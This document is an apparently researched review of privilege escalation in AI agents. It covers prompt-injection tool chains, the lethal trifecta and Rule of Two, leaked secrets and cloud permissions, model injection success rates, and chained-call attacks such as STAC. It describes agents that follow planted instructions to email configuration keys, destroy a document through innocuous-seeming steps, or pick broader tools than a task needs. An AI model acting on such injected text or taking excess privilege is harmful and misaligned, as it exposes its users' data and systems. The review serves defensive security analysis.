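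*Conflux* (2026) gives a third definition, which doesn't rely on the minimal set. Under this definition, an action escalates privilege if any party whose input influenced it lacks permission to take that action. This extends the confused-deputy formula to everyone who contributed to the decision. For example, if a web page leads the release assistant to run a command, that command is an escalation whether or not the task needed it, because the page's author has no right to run commands on the company's machine.

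That replaces one hard problem with another, deciding what counts as influence. Release notes are supposed to influence the release assistant. If a note about a changed function leads the agent to edit the company's code, the edit would also be an escalation under a strict reading, since the note's author has no right to edit that code. *Conflux* describes prompt injection as input that makes the model treat data as an instruction or lets data determine a tool, a recipient or a step in the plan. In real work, it can be hard to tell whether data informed the plan or determined its next step.

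### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers who cannot specify the minimal set for every task can still rule out certain combinations of abilities. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

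A chain requires three things: access to private data, exposure to strangers' text, and a way to send data out. If any of them is missing, there are no chains, even if the agent has a hundred tools for reading private data. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

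Some of these factors are hard to eliminate. An email tool gives the agent access to private data, and it also brings in untrusted content because anyone can send an email. Willison describes the ways to communicate externally as almost limitless. If a tool can load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, the address can carry stolen data. Software companies have still fixed most of the reported cases by closing the outward channel. A company can do this for its own product, but when users combine tools from different suppliers, no supplier controls the combination.

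The trifecta concerns data theft, and an attacker who wants lasting access may have no need to send data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the three properties to cover more of these attacks:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these within a session. If it needs all three without starting a new session, it should not work without supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta gives an example for each pair. A travel assistant may search the web and use a customer's private details (A and B) if a person confirms every booking. A research assistant may browse freely and fill in forms (A and C) inside a sandbox with no private data. An internal coding agent may change production systems (B and C)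 if filters admit only text from trusted authors.

The release assistant has all three properties, and each remedy has a drawback. Without access to the company's code, the assistant could not compare that code with the release notes. Having a person approve every command that changes something or uses the network would defeat much of the purpose of automating the job. The assistant reads only a dozen libraries' websites, so filtering by author looks easiest, but the filter would let the attacker's page through because the attacker has taken over one of those websites.

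In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison also objects that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things) as safe. An agent with both may do harm without any private data. For instance, an agent with an empty cloud account could still run up a large bill by running an attacker's programs. Counting a cloud account as a "sensitive system" under B would close this gap in the rule, but it would make B so broad that few useful agents would lack it.

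Sources also disagree about whether an agent can give up one of the properties partway through a session. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet with A and C, then gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Parkinson and colleagues adopt the rule but make the properties "sticky", so a session keeps every property it has had until someone discards the agent's context. Under their version, the agent in Meta's example could not go on to access internal systems, because it would still count as having C.

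Stickiness makes good sense for A and B, because a planted instruction stays in the context after the agent closes the web page, and a secret stays there after the agent closes the file. The case is weaker for C, since an agent that can no longer send messages cannot leak what it reads afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that their version cannot follow data passed to an unrelated party. If one session summarizes a hostile web page and another reads the summary, the planted instruction may reach the second session.

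They also turn the rule into a price. An agent pays for extra authority from a budget, and the price includes a multiplier of 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Having one of the three properties gives a multiplier of 1.5, and having two gives 3. The system refuses the third outright. The price also depends on the power of the operation, but not on the number of tools. Their illustrative scale counts reading as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. They present the scheme as a research proposal and leave open how well it would work.

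Meta warns that its rule does not protect against excessive privileges or replace least privilege. The rule treats an agent with only A and B the same whether it can access one folder or every file in the company.

### Agents that gain tools over time

In a *privilege ratchet*, an agent gains abilities easily and rarely loses them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "capability ratchet" in agents that write their own tools. These agents save tools that worked and reuse them in later tasks, so a dangerous tool stays in the library if it proves useful. Because the agent wrote the tool alone, people outside the system may not have reviewed it.

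An agent that writes its own tools certainly adds paths to escalation, but it may not extend its access. The new tools normally run under the agent's existing account. If the release assistant saved a script that uploads files, the script could do nothing the shell couldn't already do. Lin and colleagues tested 40 planted payloads on Hermes, an agent framework built around this kind of self-modification, and all 40 persisted. This is good evidence that harmful additions survive, but it doesn't measure how far they extended the agent's access.

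Permissions can also accumulate, which directly extends the agent's reach. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user tired of approval prompts chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while the agent is working in a sales project. The approval records the tool's name but not the folder, so later in the task the agent searches the user's entire home directory without asking. It then sends sensitive files from that directory with an email tool the user had also approved. Each approval was reasonable when the user gave it. Chu describes a similar process within a session, called *capability creep*, in which an agent gains access over successive calls until it has more than any single task requires.

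Adding a tool is most dangerous when it supplies a capability that an attack needs and the agent lacked. An agent that can read private files and send messages might run safely for a year because it reads only text its owner wrote. If someone then connects a web reader, the agent also reads text from strangers, which can contain injected instructions. A reviewer who looked only at the web reader would probably approve it, but it raises the number of possible attack chains from zero to however many the other tools allow.

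Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes that the system remove some of an agent's capabilities when a specified event occurs during a task, and restore them only in a newly authorized task.

### The OpenClaw study

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct numerical claim that escalation accelerates. OpenClaw is an agent system that people run on their own machines. In the tested configuration, several agents could propose actions for it to execute. Jamshidi and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick against a set of prepared attacks. They report an "escalation curvature" of 0.08 and conclude that privilege grows more than proportionally with the attacker's capability.

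The study gives no fitted curve or margin of error for that number. Its simplest test of the same relationship is the correlation between attacker capability and *privilege drift*, its measure of unintended gains in authority. That correlation is 0.235 across nine data points, and with so few points it would have to be about 0.67 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. These data therefore do not establish that drift rises with capability, let alone that it accelerates.

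Some of the result also follows from how the model defines its measures. Attacker capability includes the ability to acquire credentials and the attacker's existing local privilege, while the privilege score counts the credentials within reach. An attacker rated as stronger partly for being able to obtain credentials will therefore tend to end up with more of them. The study's formal definition of curvature applies to its attack-surface score, which multiplies four factors for each point of exposure: the probability of a successful exploit, its impact, the resulting gain in privilege and how long the exposure lasts. If two of these rise in proportion to capability, their product rises with the square of capability, so the curve bends upwards even though neither factor accelerates.

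The study's headline result is that the compromise rate rose with the number of agents, from 24% of trials with one agent to 86% with seven, when the system executed an action if any agent proposed it. Jamshidi and colleagues state that the risk follows 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for n independent chances. With p = 0.24, this gives 0.56, 0.75 and 0.85 for three, five and seven agents, and the study reports observed rates of 0.57, 0.75 and 0.86.

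This close match is surprising because the formula assumes that the agents fail independently. Seven agents drawn from three models must include some that share a model, and those agents probably share weaknesses. The results for a majority rule, under which at least half the agents must propose the same action, are also inconsistent with independent failures. If failures were independent, the majority would be compromised in about 15% of trials with three agents and about 6% with seven, but the study's rates were 33% and 48%.

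The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. With three agents, at least one was compromised in 57% of trials and at least two in 33%. That implies an average of at least 0.90 compromised agents per trial, or at least 0.30 per agent, whereas the single-agent rate was 0.24. Either agents were compromised more often in a group, which the study does not suggest, or the figures do not all describe the same process. The figures for defences also conflict. Average drift falls by 0.12 in one set of results, from 0.21 to 0.09, but by 0.02 in another.

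The qualitative point about agents is still reasonable, because each additional agent that reads the attacker's text and can trigger an action on its own gives the injection another chance to work. In the probability example, each such agent raises the first factor, the 0.2 that limited every later route.

The study does not carry that point over to tools, because it varied the number of agents and the attacker's capability and never the number of tools. Its privilege score in fact assumes diminishing returns from tools:

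privilege = α × (number of credentials) + β × log(number of possible actions + 1).

Under this formula, every credential adds the same amount, while each new action adds less than the one before. Going from one action to two adds about 0.41β, and going from ten to eleven adds about 0.09β. Jamshidi and colleagues chose the logarithm so that a long list of tools would not inflate the score. An experiment to test whether added tools multiply the paths to escalation would have to keep the credentials and the number of agents fixed and change only the tools.

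## Measurements of exposed tools, stored secrets and excess permissions

For a prompt injection to spread through the release assistant, there must be tools it can combine, a working secret those tools can reach, and a cloud identity with more access than the task requires. Researchers and security companies measured how common each condition was in 2025 and 2026, but they sampled different populations and used different methods.

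### Tools that can form a chain

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, tested 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers to find those that could play one of three roles in the theft of private data. They took the servers from two online directories and a list on GitHub, and included only those that a standard package runner could start directly.

| Role | What the tool does | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
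|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Fetches text that a stranger may have written | 487 | 128 |
| Privacy access | Reads local files or the user's private data | 406 | 155 |
| Network access | Sends or publishes text to the outside world | 190 | 96 |

In all, 1,062 tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%) could play at least one role. Some could play more than one, so the rows add up to more than these totals.

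The researchers' analysis program, MCP-SEC, first used a language model to identify the roles each tool could play, based on the descriptions and inputs of all the tools on its server. Three reviewers checked the results and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 suspect tools. The program then ran these through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using prompts that named the tool to call. Where possible, the researchers planted fake secrets and marked text so they could check in the log whether the tool had fetched, read or sent them. This second check confirmed only 1,062 of the suspect tools.

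Many of the other 4,604 may still be usable in an attack. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily get, others depended on databases or other software, and several did not run at all. The 8.7% figure therefore probably underestimates the share of tools with these abilities. It also includes tools that work as intended, since being able to fetch web pages is enough to qualify.

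Only two servers offered all three roles, so nearly every chain needs tools from more than one server. Choosing one confirmed tool for each role gives about 37.6 million combinations across the 1,360 servers, but nobody installs all of those servers. If users picked servers from this sample at random, about 4% of those with five servers and about 21% of those with ten would have tools for all three roles. Real users choose servers that suit their work, and coding agents usually come with a shell and a file reader, so the share is probably higher among coding agents.

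Zhao and colleagues illustrate such a chain with a theft of keys. A user asks an assistant for recent social media posts about a security conference. An attacker has published a post that mentions the conference and tells any AI assistant reading it to run a supposed diagnostic. The assistant fetches the post with one tool, opens its own MCP configuration file with a second and emails the contents to the attacker with a third, and all three tools work as designed. The file lists the assistant's servers and can contain their keys.

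The researchers also tested ten chains of real tools, ten times each, with Cursor set to run without approvals. Nine chains combined tools from different servers, and one used a single Microsoft 365 server. Data reached the attacker in 36 of the 100 trials and at least once in nine of the ten chains. The most successful chain worked eight times. The one that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for creating folders in a record collection, and the researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use together. A path count would weight this chain the same as the most successful one.

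Results also depended heavily on the model. On one chain of popular tools, all 75 attempts failed against each of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while 45 of 60 succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and 53 of 75 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Approval prompts could have stopped some of these attacks, but many people turn them off. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones approve everything automatically.

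### Flaws and silent changes in MCP servers

A server can play a role in a chain without having any flaw. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the flaws themselves. Kraishan downloaded the source code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and used a scanner to search it for 31 suspicious patterns, without running the code. Only 56% of the 294 findings he checked by hand were real, so the study also gives rates corrected for the scanner's errors.

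The most common serious problem was accepting network requests without authentication. The scanner found signs of this in 9.6% of servers, or 6.8% after correction. The corrected rates were much lower for overly broad permissions (0.2%) and careless handling of secrets (0.3%). About 7.6% of servers had at least one serious flaw. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, a much-discussed attack on MCP, but it would miss disguised ones. One person did all the manual checks, and Kraishan treats the corrected rates as lower bounds.

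These figures are compatible with the 27.2% that Zhao and colleagues found, because an agent can have a complete chain even if none of its servers has a flaw.

A check of a server's code also goes out of date quickly. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 4.2%, the server had kept its name but its remote address had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not record tool definitions, so a server can gain a new role in a chain without any change to its registry entry.

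### Secrets in code, on machines and in configuration files

Most large counts of leaked secrets come from GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding and managing them. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, up 34% from the year before. That growth rate implies about 21.4 million for 2024, but the previous edition gave 23.8 million, which *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes. GitGuardian had reprocessed its older data with a stricter filter for false positives, which removed about a tenth of the 2024 count.

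Public repositories are also a poor guide to what an agent can find on a company's machine. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored and in 32.2% of the internal ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to companies that use its scanner, and those companies may not be typical. A gap this large is still plausible, because programmers are less careful with code they expect to stay private.

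The best data on secrets stored on machines come from an attack in November 2025, when malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and copied secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 still worked, or about one for every two machines, though they were surely not spread evenly. A histogram in the web version of GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) shows that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, but the full report says about 30%. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would rarely have removed it.

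This sample is close to the release assistant's situation because 59% of the machines were build servers rather than personal computers. The sample isn't random, since every machine in it had installed a compromised package, but installing one probably has little to do with how the machine's owner stored keys. The malware didn't search agents' memory folders, so it may have missed some secrets.

Most of the working secrets did not give direct access to a cloud account. GitGuardian found 1,071 working GitHub tokens in the stolen data and, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), hundreds of cloud credentials. A GitHub token can still let an attacker change the software a company ships. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) traced what 119 working GitHub tokens found on public websites could access. Together, the tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270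 of them private, and 20 of the tokens could be used to modify automated build and deployment steps. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, while some gave access to none.

In MCP configuration files, the target in Zhao and colleagues' example, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when the company checked them. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often tell users to paste keys into the file. We can't turn its count into a rate without knowing how many files it scanned. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports a very low rate of 9 GitHub tokens in 5,659 configurations from the directory mcp.so, but those configurations were examples that developers had published for others to copy. Neither study covers the private configuration file on a user's own machine, where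 an injected instruction would send the agent and where a working key is most likely to be.

Container images leaked working keys more often than code did. GitGuardian searched for company registries that were open to the internet by mistake. It found secrets in 18% of the images it scanned there, and 60% of the cloud credentials in those images worked. The sample includes only companies that had left a registry open, so the rate for other companies may well be lower.

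Coding agents may also have added to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December, the Claude Code rate had fallen to that of human programmers. The 3.2% average is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, because an average cannot exceed the highest month.

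All of these counts depend on what scanners recognize. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines what scanners miss in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill can contain a password in an ordinary sentence or print one into the agent's context, and existing detectors cover neither case.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

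A secret found in an old file is useful to an attacker only if nobody has revoked it. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. The summary of GitGuardian's report describes this as 64% of secrets leaked in 2022, which is too broad because the test covered only confirmed secrets, and most strings that a scanner flags are never confirmed as working.

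Demir and colleagues searched about 10 million websites, using page data from September 2025, and found around 2 million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services. Only 1,748 worked, including 283 AWS keys. Most of the rest were ordinary identifiers that happened to match the pattern for a GitHub token. The working credentials had been public for 12 months on average.

The researchers then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, about half of the exposed credentials had disappeared from the websites, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Owners of AWS keys did better than most, revoking 55% of them. Removing a key from a web page or a settings file does not disable copies that somebody has already made.

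These keys were on public websites, so an attacker could collect them without going through an agent. The results are more useful as evidence of how slowly people revoke a key, even after being told it is public. The owner of a key leaked from a private machine gets no such warning, so the key may well stay valid longer.

### Old keys and broad cloud permissions

Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software, publishes yearly figures on thousands of organisations that use its products. Its 2023 figure for the metadata service comes from Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement*, and its 2025 figure comes from *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). The other figures below come from the November 2026 report.

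| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Why it matters in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS users with an active key whose oldest key is over three years old | 20% (2023) | 30% (2026) | Old keys keep working for whoever finds them |
| AWS machines that require the newer metadata service | 21% (2023) | About 50% (2025) | Stops most relayed requests, but not an agent's shell |
| Organisations whose GitHub pipelines use only short-lived credentials for AWS | 37% (2024) | 54% (2026) | Leaves no lasting AWS key in the pipeline |
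| Organisations with a policy on where AWS requests may come from | 40% (2025) | 55% (2026) | Can make copied credentials useless elsewhere |
| Organisations that run machines in the AWS account that manages all their others | 9% (2025) | 14% (2026) | One compromised machine can endanger every account |

Old keys became more common even as pipelines moved away from them. This can happen when a company gives new pipelines short-lived credentials but never deletes the keys it issued earlier. The engineer's key in the release assistant's settings file is one of these leftover keys. Among organisations that use GitHub's build service, 46% still had long-lived keys for AWS, compared with 78% for Google Cloud and 95% for Azure.

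The figure for policies on where requests come from overstates how well organisations are protected. Datadog counted an organisation if any of its policies contained a relevant condition, and most of these policies protect individual storage folders. Only 2.3% of organisations used policies that restrict identities across several accounts. An attacker with a copied credential could therefore be blocked from one folder but still start programs.

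The metadata figure matters most for agents that can fetch pages but have no shell, because the newer version of the metadata service rejects simple page requests. Kraishan found code that fetches addresses without checking them in about 1% of MCP servers. The metadata figure also depends on whether one averages across organisations or counts all machines. In the 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, the average organisation required the newer version on 47% of its machines, but only 32% of all machines required it. Organisations with many machines must therefore have tended to require it on a smaller share of them.

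Excess permissions are harder to count than old keys, because what a permission allows depends on the roles that already exist in the account. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of a ready-made policy for using the AWS software marketplace. The policy looks harmless, but its holder can become an administrator of the account by the same path that the release role left open. AWS and Google offer tools that can find permissions to remove by comparing those a program has with those it uses, but they would not flag a dangerous permission that the program needs.

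Datadog's data on AI services cover the keys that programs use to call a model. Nearly half of the organisations that used Google's Gemini service had long-lived Gemini keys, and 17% of those that used Amazon Bedrock had long-lived Bedrock keys. In Azure, 97% left the default long-lived keys available. A thief can use such a key to run models at the owner's expense, but the key is separate from the agent's execution role. The AgentCorruption attack on AWS AgentCore showed that a default role can grant very broad permissions, but we cannot infer from one platform's default how many customers keep it.

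### Whether the conditions occur together

These rates can't be multiplied to find the share of companies open to a full cascade, because the studies counted different things (tools, repositories, machines, cloud users and organisations). Even if they had all counted companies, the separate rates would leave a wide range of possible answers. Suppose that 40% of companies have a complete tool chain, 40% have a working secret within its reach, and 40% have an identity with excess permissions behind that secret. The share meeting all three conditions could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and would be 6.4% if the conditions were independent.

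These conditions are probably not independent. In Kraishan's raw results, about 2% of servers had more than one kind of flaw, roughly twice the share expected if the flaws were independent. Servers that had changed silently also had nearly three times the odds of a serious flaw, which Kraishan attributes to generally careless development. If companies follow the same pattern, 6.4% would be too low. But some conditions may be less likely to occur together. A young company that runs many agents has had little time to accumulate three-year-old keys. An older company with many such keys may not yet give agents access to its build machines.

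Settling this would require a sample of machines that run agents. For each machine, researchers would have to record whether strangers' text reaches the agent, which secrets the agent can open, whether those secrets still work, what each one permits, and which steps need a person's approval. The Shai-Hulud data cover which secrets were accessible on thousands of machines and whether those secrets still worked. Demir and colleagues cover what 119 GitHub tokens permitted, but those tokens came from websites rather than from the same machines.

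## Controlled experiments on tool chains and injected instructions

An attacker who relies on prompt injection can't use a working key on a build machine until an agent acts on the injected text. In controlled experiments, researchers choose the model, the tools and the planted instruction, so they can measure how often agents act on it and how far the attack then gets, though most experiments cover a single hop.

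### How often models follow planted instructions

AI developers test the first hop before they release a model, and publish the results in a *system card*, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tests for indirect injection with a benchmark it built with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a graphical interface. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so the scores no longer distinguished better models from worse ones.

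On the new benchmark, 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

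These rates are far below the 0.2 used for this step in the earlier probability example. At Opus 5's rate, the maximum probability that one attempt causes a full cascade falls from 20% to 0.2%. That protects a single company well, but some agents are still likely to follow the instruction when many companies' agents read the same page. If 10,000 companies each ran an agent that read one library's release notes once, about 20 of those agents would follow an instruction planted there.

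The rate also depends on where the agent works. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported a second set of figures from the Opus 4.8 system card, for an agent that operates a web browser. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. Safeguards, which are protections Anthropic adds around the model, cut this to 0.5%. The older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% without safeguards, and Mythos Preview, which was not on sale, had 5.9%. Opus 4.8 can therefore have a single-attempt rate of 0.5% in one test and 31.5% in another.

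The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is an excellent result, though about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The headline's claim applies to Anthropic's own software. A company that calls the model from its own harness may not have the same safeguards and should not assume the same attack success rate.

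The release assistant is closer to a coding agent than to a browser agent. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for injections against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed them in response to what the model did, and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the sibling of Fable 5, had the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark up to that point.

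Companies often give routine jobs to cheaper models, so the flagship's rate may not describe the agent a company runs. The gap between models can be large, as it was in the tool-chain tests by Zhao and colleagues. Some cheaper models are catching up. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

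Comparing developers is harder. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on injection, which covers known attacks against connectors (links between the model and outside services). It gives a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack rate. The score doesn't measure how the model would do against attacks its developer has not seen, or in a browser or a shell.

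He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Context Gets Root* that GPT-5.5 resisted a plain injection in one test. They had OpenAI's coding agent Codex work on a repository containing an instruction to start a server with an obvious backdoor. Codex read the instruction, inspected the server's code, recognized the backdoor and refused to start the server. Other attack routes in the same study succeeded, so such a refusal is not enough to protect a system.

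### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often change the wording and try again. The rates below come from different tests, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
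| Opus 4.8, current Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, current Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates as high as 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The second row comes from VentureBeat. Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 less than they later helped Opus 4.8 in the browser. Even with safeguards, an attacker had a 57.1% chance of succeeding against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts. In a constrained coding environment, however, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

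Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. At a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, 10 independent attempts against Opus 4.5 would succeed at least once 38% of the time, close to the observed 33.6%. With 100 attempts, that figure would rise to 99%, well above the observed 63%. Against Opus 4.6, independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once within the first 25, but about a fifth of the attacks had still failed after 200.

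The most likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others, so further attempts add little once the easy scenarios have been compromised. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any one company's risk. The company is safer than the average suggests if its release assistant resembles one of the harder scenarios, but if it resembles an easy one, the attacker may need only a few versions of the planted text.

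The agent's job also affects how many attempts an attacker gets. The release assistant reads each library's notes once per version, so 15 attempts through one page would take 15 releases. An agent that answers customers' emails might read 15 messages from the same stranger in an hour.

### Chains of harmless-looking calls

A low injection rate makes the cascade rarer, but it doesn't limit what happens once an agent has accepted the attacker's task. The agent could still stop if it noticed where its tool calls were leading. *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice. In one case, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything, and finally to clear out all archives. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they destroy the only copy of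 the document.

The researchers generated 483 such cases automatically. A language model received a description of a simulated workplace and its tools, then planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful. A second component ran each call in the simulation and repaired any that failed, so every finished chain could work. Another model then wrote believable user requests that led to every call except the last. These requests and their results became a ready-made chat history.

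The agent under test then received the history as though it had already done the earlier steps, and an attacking model asked it to do the final one. The attacking model had up to three turns and could adapt its request to the agent's replies. A judge rated progress towards the harmful goal from −3 to 3, and only a 3 counted as success.

By the third turn, the attack had succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across eight models. The rate was between 91.3% and 95.0% for seven of them, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and several open models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and 77.8% for the eighth, Magistral-Small. Li and colleagues attribute Magistral-Small's lower rate to weaker ability, because it refused only about 3% of requests and sometimes failed to complete the harmful ones. The attack might therefore succeed more often against a more capable version of the model.

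The 91.2% figure is strong evidence that these models judged requests one at a time, but weaker evidence about the effect of chaining requests, because the harmful final request often succeeded without a chain. On the 390 cases set in the four more complex workplaces, a single request for the final step worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Some of that gap comes from the full attack having more tries than the single request, which had only one. For GPT-4.1, on all 483 cases, the full attack's success rate rose from 87.4% on the first turn to 93.4% by the third.

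STAC also differs from the release assistant's situation because its attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account, and can supply a false history. Li and colleagues left indirect injection for later work. A model trained to resist instructions in web pages may still follow those from its user, so how often injections succeed against it does not predict how it would do against STAC. In Anthropic's tests without production safeguards, for example, Opus 5.5 resisted injection at least as well as Opus 5, but as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

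The attacker in the main test knew a great deal, including what data the simulated workplace held. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real MCP servers for files and a browser, in which the attacker could see only the tool descriptions. Against GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 35.5% of 32 tasks when the researchers prepared and checked the chains in advance, and in 12.5% when the attacking model improvised. With so few tasks, the true rate for prepared chains could be from about 20% to a little over 50%. Preparation seems to help, but the success rate was still far below 91%.

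The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to plan the attacks and to judge them, in order to keep the scoring consistent. They suggest that follow-up work add checks by other models and by people. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, so the headline rate is not a measure of the agents companies use at the end of 2026.

Li and colleagues also tried adding safety instructions to the prompt. The instruction that worked best at first required GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call. It reduced the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate was back up to 86.7%. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same workplaces remained more effective, with a final rate of 78.1%. Giving the attacker the exact text of the defence lowered the success rate by 7 to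 10 percentage points. The attacker then argued openly against the defence, which gave the agent more reasons to refuse than simply continuing the conversation did.

These instructions all rely on the agent to check its own actions. Li and colleagues did not test a separate monitor that inspects the action log or compares the system's state before and after the agent acts. Such a monitor might well detect that the last copy of a file was gone, even if every request had sounded reasonable.

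Researchers have also searched agent software itself for dangerous combinations of tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues on 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. Wu and colleagues used *fuzzing*, which feeds a program many varied inputs to find the ones that make it misbehave. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool and 63 needed only one.

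This supports the claim that tools create risks in combination, and reviewing each tool separately would have missed most of these faults. It also supports the earlier point that most combinations are useless to an attacker. If the tools were spread evenly, each of the 20 applications would have about 50, for a total of roughly 24,000 possible pairs. That is about 24 times the number of tools, but multi-tool vulnerabilities were only about five times as common as single-tool ones.

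### Choosing more privilege than a task needs

An attacker gains more from hijacking an agent that already tends to use its most powerful tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with no attacker present. This is the 11-model test that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. For a question about a user's calendar, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one might open the whole workspace, including email and files. All six tools can do the task. The researchers had two language models check this for every tool and then human experts review the scenarios, because an agent would be right to use a broad tool if the narrow ones couldn't do the task.

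The agent has up to five turns. When it calls a narrow tool, the simulation can return a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The agent can retry, try another narrow tool or switch to a broad one. Yang and colleagues count the case as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before it has tried every narrow one.

The rates ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table gives results for six of the eleven models. The first column covers tasks that involve managing computer infrastructure, which are closest to the release assistant's work. The other three columns cover kinds of excess privilege across all types of task.

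| Model | Infrastructure tasks | More authority than needed | Wider scope than needed | Longer-lasting access than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 14.4% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
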